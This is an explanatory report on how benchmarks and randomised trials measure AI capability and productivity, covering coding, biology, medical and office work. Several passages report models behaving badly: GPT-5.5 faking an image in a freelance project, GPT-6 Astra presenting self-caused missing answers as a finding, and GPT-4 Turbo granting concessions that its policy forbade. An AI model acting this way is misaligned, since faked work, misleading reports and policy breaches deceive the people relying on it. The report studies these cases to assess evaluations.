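The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly failed the same few questions every time. It scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so its answers hardly varied between runs. Its score dropped to 92.4% only when it had to get every variant in a family of questions right, because one wrong variant failed the whole family. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied. Asking again can expose an answer that varies but not a mistake that the model always makes.

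The 86% is probably too low an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of older models had failed it. They also ran the models without tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects.

Individual human raters, working without calculators or the web, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had already dropped those that fewer than three of four raters could solve. The top five models all beat that on a single try. The raters didn't attempt the variants, but if their errors were independent, a person would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴). So these results don't establish that the best models are less reliable than people. But models and people do struggle with different tasks,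 since counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

### Weak construct validity

Even a benchmark with correct answers, private questions and a fair grader may not measure what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review from November 2025, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored the results.

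τ-Bench Airline is a good example of the problem. A model plays a customer service agent for an airline, with a simulated customer, a database and a policy to follow. It would be natural to read a high score as evidence that the model could do the job. But real customers argue, and only some of the tasks include a customer who keeps pressing for an exception to the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues looked separately at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for a concession. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but an airline that chose between these models by overall score would have missed a difference that could cost it a lot of money.

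### When scores are too low

A model can also fail a test of something it is able to do. Researchers call this under-elicitation when the cause is a setup that doesn't bring out the model's full ability, such as one that lacks a suitable tool. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some evaluations, and that adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

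Grading mistakes can also make models look less capable than they are. A bug in one of METR's task suites led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

The most dramatic case is again τ-Bench Airline, where Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official solution that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers measured how often each of 13 models would succeed on a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged only 1.6% on those tasks.

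The correction may have gone too far. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which can happen because a task is hard. But they checked each one by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

Scores also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept rising as the agents processed more text, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. A test with a low limit on text would have recorded a lower score. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at high effort. More effort helps with some tasks more than others. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

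Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its runs in Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which they are for someone who needs the answer. But refusals provide very little evidence about what the model is able to do.

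This makes a success stronger evidence about capability than a failure. If the logs show that a model completed a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. If it failed, it might still have succeeded with another tool, a larger budget or a second attempt. The merge study has this weakness as a measure of capability, but it is still a fair test of whether people could use the code without further work.

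### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several groups have tried to narrow the gap by testing models on work that people do for money.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts from 44 occupations | 240 past freelance projects | 11 tasks that staff do regularly |
| Standard | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a professional's | The standard expected of employees |
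| Top result | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) | 15.8% at least as good (Fable 5) | 65% of requirements met (October 2026) |

OpenAI's GDPval is the closest to saturation. Its tasks take professionals seven hours on average, and most involve research and writing. Brand and Burnham report that experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's 60% of the time and judged the two equal another 14% of the time.

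Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, which scores models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win about 44% of their matchups. Yet GPT-6 Astra did better on several of the firm's other tests. It took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done worse because it stopped working sooner. Because Elo scores only compare models with each other, they can't be used to update the 74% figure.

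The Remote Labor Index is much harder. Its projects come from the freelance platform Upwork and include animated advertisements, product designs and floor plans. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts their total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. A few large projects account for much of that. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports medians of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, and averages of 29 hours and about $600.

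When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, or about 38 projects. Allowing for chance, that figure could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 20%, so the improvement is real. But part of it comes from a more generous test setup. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the latest, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the newer setup, so comparing it with Fable 5 gives a clearer idea of the progress between models.

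The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. One reason is that checking the work takes the same software skills that the agents lack. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a grader had to open the 3D model to notice this. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but its error grew with the newer models, so it would have greatly exaggerated the speed of progress.

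Models were no less likely to succeed on the projects that took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon. METR's method depends on models succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer, a relationship that may hold in software but not across remote work as a whole.

Epoch AI's test comes closest to an ordinary job, because the models have to gather context and meet the standard set for employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models. None of the six models Hong tested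 in November met the employee standard either.

Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered is sensible when a test is meant to show what remains to be automated, but the average score can then stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

These benchmarks deal fairly well with the grading problem, because experts can notice things that an automated test misses. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the experts compare the results, or whether they judge as a paying client would or go by appearances. The choice of tasks is still a problem. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results graders can easily look at or listen to, which tilts it towards multimedia work, where models are weak. The index may therefore understate what they can do in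 other freelance work.

For office jobs, by contrast, benchmark scores probably overstate what AI can do. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets a complete brief and all the files it needs, then works alone. No client changes their mind halfway through, and no colleague has to explain what the brief left out. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people can delegate many separate tasks, but not that AI could replace whole jobs.

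These percentages are also hard to convert into time saved. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project the AI leaves unfinished, even if a professional could finish it in ten minutes, so it can understate how much AI helps someone willing to do the rest. Epoch AI's scoring gives partial credit, but the missing 35% may be the hardest part. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking as models improve. How much time they save overall will depend partly on how long checking and repairs take, which none of the three benchmarks measures.

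## Randomised trials with software developers

When researchers time developers from start to finish, the total includes checking and repairing what the AI produced. Estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI is harder. Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't gives a poor estimate, because the AI users may work on newer projects, have less experience, or choose tasks that suit AI.

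Random assignment deals with this problem. Suppose a developer lists 20 tasks and flips a coin for each to decide whether AI is allowed. Hard tasks are equally likely to land in either group, so the average time for the no-AI tasks is an estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken, on average, without AI. One group may still get more hard tasks by chance, but this matters less as the number of tasks grows, and the confidence interval allows for it.

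### Randomising tasks or people

Researchers can randomly assign AI access by task or by developer. Randomising by task usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Suppose developers doing identical work differ in speed, with a standard deviation of 50% of the average. If eight developers get AI and eight don't, these differences alone produce a standard error of 25 percentage points (50 × √(1/8 + 1/8)), however many tasks each person completes. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 49 points either side of the estimate. If all 16 do some tasks with AI and some without, researchers can compare each developer's speed with and without AI, so differences in personal speed largely cancel out.

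When a trial randomises tasks, developers choose which tasks to submit, and they may leave out a tedious job if random assignment could force them to do it without AI. Randomising people removes most of this temptation, because a person's group doesn't depend on the tasks they submit. But everyone who joins must accept that they may go weeks or months without AI, so the trial may lose the people who rely on it most.

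### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR randomised tasks. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

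The developers split larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes after a colleague's review.

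To estimate the effect, METR fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + error

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is e^*β* − 1. This gives METR's estimate of a 19% increase, with its interval from 2% to 39%.

The equation includes the developers' forecasts because some tasks are much bigger than others. Before this adjustment, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly bigger. Developers had forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the no-AI tasks. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't bias the comparison, because developers made them before the coin flip.

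Poor timekeeping doesn't seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. The interval is less secure, because METR's main method doesn't account for how the result might have differed with another 16 developers. When METR resampled developers as well as tasks, the interval, whose lower end was already close to zero, became somewhat wider.

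### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but METR measured a 19% increase, a gap of 39 percentage points. In terms of speed, the developers believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, while METR measured 0.84 times.

Experts' forecasts were no more accurate. METR described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts a 38% reduction.

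The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could partly rank tasks by how useful it would be. There was no slowdown on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least help.

One possible reason for the error is that AI made the work feel easier. One developer said that using it "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps for reasons other than speed. *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024), an earlier trial at Microsoft, found that regular use made developers see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, while their trust in the code stayed the same.

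Subtracting 40 points from every developer's estimate would be a mistake, because the figure comes from 16 people using tools that are now obsolete.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against six.

The first of the five is overconfidence. The developers were free to ignore AI, so if they had known when it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it. They were also experts on their own code, so AI had less to add. Slowdowns were larger on the kinds of tasks they had done often, and one developer estimated that AI saved him three hours on a job that involved a tool he had never used.

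The other three explanations concern the limits of the AI. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a developer needed to know about them wasn't written down. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer "wasted at least an hour" on an AI attempt before doing the job by hand.

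The effect of inexperience with Cursor is harder to assess. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Just one developer initially reported more than 50 hours of experience, and that developer appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. With him included, the speedup among experienced users was roughly zero.

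AI may also have led people to do more than the task required. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on AI-allowed tasks, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. Cheating seems unimportant, since METR found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks.

These explanations are much less certain than the overall result. METR had 246 tasks in total, which was too few to compare subgroups reliably, and it tested many subgroups.

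Some participants have criticised the trial or the conclusions people drew from it. Several told METR that their tasks were smaller than usual, and some felt that taking part had led them to overuse AI. After the results came out, one said he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Another said he had worked on one task at a time, but expected the biggest gains from running several agents in parallel. The last two points suggest the trial missed some of AI's benefits, though neither explains why AI slowed people down on the tasks they did submit.

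The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI did not speed up these developers on this kind of task. It is weak evidence about AI today, because models' time horizons have grown so much since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up developers in the same setting, and that AI might already help on new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Trials that found gains

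Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps. In Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a simple JavaScript web server 55.8% faster than those without it. If that means 55.8% less time, the uplift is 2.3x. But the exercise was small and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues point out that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

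*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot before their colleagues. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

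| Trial | Participants | Tool | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Recruited developers | Copilot | Time on one set exercise | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 employees at three companies | Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46%) |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts on large open-source projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Time on tasks set in advance | 19% longer (2% to 39%) |

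The company trials had about 300 times as many people as METR's, yet their confidence interval is about as wide, partly because pull requests are a noisy measure. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none.

Another reason is that many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. If Copilot increases users' output by 26% but only 42.5% of a group use it, the group's output rises by 11%. Detecting an 11% effect takes about 5.5 times as many people as detecting a 26% effect. Cui and colleagues estimate the effect on users by, in essence, dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. For example, an 11% difference in output and a 42.5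 percentage point difference in use give an estimated effect of 26%. This calculation magnifies the noise as well as the effect.

The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Microsoft's estimate has almost two-thirds of the weight in the average because it was the most precise. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the average from 26% to 21%.

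Developers can also inflate a count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size probably stays fairly stable within a company. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of code builds that succeeded fell by 17%. METR avoided the counting problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether AI was allowed.

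The trials differed in their participants, tools and outcome measures, so we can't tell how much of the gap in results comes from the participants. Experience may explain some of it, since less experienced developers gained more in the company trials and METR's participants were experts on their projects. Based on the tools alone, we would expect larger gains in METR's trial, because Cursor in 2025 was much more capable than Copilot in 2022, which mainly completed lines of code.

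*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that AI's effect on productivity depends on the setting. It combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (roughly the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation within them), was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

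These averages cover very different studies, only three of them from companies and four from open-source projects. The studies also measured productivity in different ways, including completion time, number of code updates and lines of code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, while a single study typically used five. Two trials can therefore report different effects on productivity without contradicting each other.

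### How the follow-up trial broke down

In August 2025 METR began a new trial to see how much had changed. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The newcomers' projects were more varied, and some were small or recent.

METR estimated a time saving of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, with an interval for the new developers from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. The smaller saving for the new developers is a little surprising, because METR had expected AI to help more on smaller and newer projects, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

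METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. The returning developers' result looks like a big improvement on the 19% slowdown, but METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to do half their work without it, so METR lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Others took part but were selective about their tasks, and 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

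METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. At two hours per task, as in the early-2025 trial, 800 tasks would cost $80,000 instead of $240,000. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but it can't separate their effect from that of the pay cut because both changed at once.

Some developers also left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them. This can hide a speedup even when the submitted tasks are representative. Suppose half the tasks take 5 hours without AI and half take 15, and AI halves both times. The AI tasks then take 5 hours on average. If developers abandon the 15-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the completed no-AI tasks also take 5 hours on average, and AI seems to make no difference. METR's adjustment for forecasts would account for this if developers had predicted which tasks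 would be long, but not if they gave up on tasks that were unexpectedly hard.

Timing the work had become difficult too, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer finishes two tasks side by side in three hours, and each would have taken four hours without AI. The true uplift is 8/3, or 2.7x. If the developer logs three hours for each task, the records show six hours of work and an uplift of 1.3x. A developer who logs only the minutes spent typing prompts could overstate the uplift by leaving out time spent waiting or switching between tasks.

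METR heard about two further problems. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation. And some chose different tasks because AI had made those tasks quick to do, so even an accurate measure of time saved might not show how much more valuable their work had become.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI would cut five of them to 5 hours each and the other five to 1 hour each. All ten would take 100 hours without AI and 30 with it, so the true uplift is 3.3x. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial covers only work that takes 50 hours without AI and 25 with it, and the estimated uplift is 2x.

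In METR's trial, 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but nobody knows what share of the tasks was withheld. METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which would limit the bias.

In a rough reanalysis of METR's public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD also estimated that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half the data were missing and the missing half resembled the more favourable cases in the sample.

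That adjustment deliberately leans towards a high answer, but the missing tasks could be more extreme than anything in the data. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks that AI could cut to two hours was expecting a 10x uplift. If the submitted tasks took 6% less time with AI and the withheld ones really had an uplift of 10x, then

overall uplift = 1 / (0.94(1 − *w*) + 0.1*w*)

where *w* is the withheld share of work, measured by how long it would take without AI.

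| Share of work withheld | Overall uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 1.06x |
| 10% | 1.17x |
| 20% | 1.30x |
| 50% | 1.92x |

Withheld tasks would have to make up about 72% of the work to produce a 3x speedup, the median answer in METR's later survey of technical workers. A smaller share could still easily turn a small speedup into a substantial one. The 10x figure may be too high, since it is a developer's expectation and developers in the earlier trial expected too large a speedup. The calculation also leaves out the people who refused to take part, who may have gained more on all their tasks.

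### Repairing the design

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This seems the most direct way to reduce refusals, since people who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to do so for a few days. METR could also more easily make sure that they finish their tasks. But a trial of a few days can't include tasks that take a week without AI, and these may be some of the tasks where the newest agents save the most time.

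METR could also randomise people instead of tasks. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, because some would have to do all their work without AI. METR would also need many more people to get a precise answer. The trial could also end early, as the Microsoft trial did in April 2023 because developers in the control group wanted access to Copilot, even though AI coding tools were far less useful then.

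In a fixed-task experiment, researchers choose the work, so participants can't withhold tasks. This makes the experiment less realistic, since people normally know their own projects and decide what is worth doing. Time limits are another problem. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 76 participants had 25 minutes for a programming assignment, and only 42% reached the last part. The AI group completed more of every part, but a completion rate doesn't measure how much time AI would save on the whole job. Only 14 people worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

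Small experiments of this kind can also produce opposite results. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of tests at a robotics company. On the first day, developers with an AI agent were no faster on any task. In one 60-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 38 and 42 minutes. Unlike METR's participants, the developers with the agent noticed that it wasn't helping, and rated the tasks as slightly harder with it. With so few people, one slow developer could account for much of the difference.

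METR's remaining proposals are to rely more on benchmarks, questionnaires and records of ordinary AI use. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but they lose the main advantage of a trial, which is measuring what happens without it. For example, in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x across seven staff members, and METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

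Another option is to keep random assignment but compare a newer AI tool with an older one, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI ran a similar trial with 20 experienced Copilot users. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, each participant used both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Participants may accept this design more readily because they always have some AI.

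Multiplying the gains from successive tools gives a sound estimate of the total uplift over no AI only if the comparisons use the same mix of tasks and similar people. Under those conditions, if one tool gives a 1.5x uplift over no AI and its successor is 1.8x as fast again, the total would be 2.7x. Since people change what they work on as AI improves, the calculation becomes less reliable with each tool added.

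No later trial seems to have repeated METR's design with the agents of late 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) states that every study in the productivity literature examines first-generation tools, meaning code completion or chat. This is slightly overstated, because METR's participants used Cursor's agent on 55% of AI-allowed tasks in early 2025, and some participants in the follow-up used Claude Code or Codex. But the agents in both trials were much weaker than today's, and METR considers the follow-up unreliable.

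## Randomised trials in biology, medicine, teaching and office work

Coding agents can often finish a task on their own, but in a laboratory or a classroom, AI mostly gives advice, and the result depends on what a person does with it. Benchmarks test the AI without that person, and some trials have found much smaller effects than experts had expected from benchmark scores.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

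By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Safety researchers worried that such a model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

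The trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so filtering doesn't explain the result. Participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had equipment and safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

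The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

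The data on partial progress are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the other group (*p* = 0.059, meaning that a gap at least this favourable to AI would arise about 6% of the time if AI made no difference). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

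Most experts had expected more uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
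| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, but they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI. The median forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out an uplift that large. But four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of only about 1% to 13%, which rules out a 27% success rate with AI under these conditions.

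Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. A change of this size seems about right for a small trial of models that were already becoming outdated.

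### Why the benchmarks suggested more

One explanation is that the benchmarks overstate how much a model can help a novice. Experts wrote the questions in technical terms and can tell when an answer is wrong, but a novice may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

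*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. This suggests that the physical work accounts for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong answers on one task that involved analysing genetic sequences.

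Alternatively, the novices may have underused the AI. Everyone had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. If underuse were the main problem, heavier users should have done better, but neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture.

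This is fairly weak evidence against the underuse explanation, because participants chose how much to use AI. Someone whose experiment keeps failing may ask AI for help more often, which would hide a real benefit. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning some participants to several weeks of AI training and others to a few hours.

The difference matters for safety decisions because, if novices just need practice, the risk from a model could grow after its release without any change to the model. In the article on METR's website, one of the trial's organisers warns that users may learn to get more from a model over time and that other developers may build useful tools on top of it. However, Active Site made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks.

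Between the second week of the trial and the last, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. A survey of people without access to AI would therefore have overstated how helpful it was.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a person uses a model to reach an answer, compared with the model answering alone. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home,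 which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

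The transcripts show where the correct answers got lost. For GPT-4o, the figures were:

| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% |
| In the participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

So roughly half of the loss happened before GPT-4o named a relevant condition and half afterwards. The early losses came partly from incomplete descriptions. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message left out information that the model needed. (In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.)

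The later losses came from participants choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where human accuracy was below 20%. Then they replaced the participants with another AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, so testing with them would have missed most of the problem. They also did badly on different scenarios than people did.

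The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache can describe it without remembering a script. The data also date from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking follow-up questions, which would address the incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users or just widen the gap. Their trial can't settle this because it wasn't designed to measure how results change as models improve.

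### Stronger models and office work

Merali's experiments do measure this, by randomly assigning people to models of different strength. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. Merali (2025), a second paper with the same title, used the same approach with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Both relate people's results to how much computation was used to train the model they were given.

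| For each tenfold increase in training computation | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | About 6% less, not statistically significant |
| Quality of the work | 0.18 standard deviations higher | No clear change |

Training computation doesn't account for improvements in training methods, so Merali also compared models by release date. In the 2025 experiment, each year of progress cut the time people took by about 8%. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the time by 34%, an uplift of 1.5x for the newer model over the older one. Time horizons grew more than threefold a year between 2019 and 2025. Both figures can be true, because a model that can handle longer tasks needn't save much more time on a job that takes 25 minutes, the average without AI in this experiment. The contrast is a good reason not to treat growth on a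 benchmark as growth in productivity.

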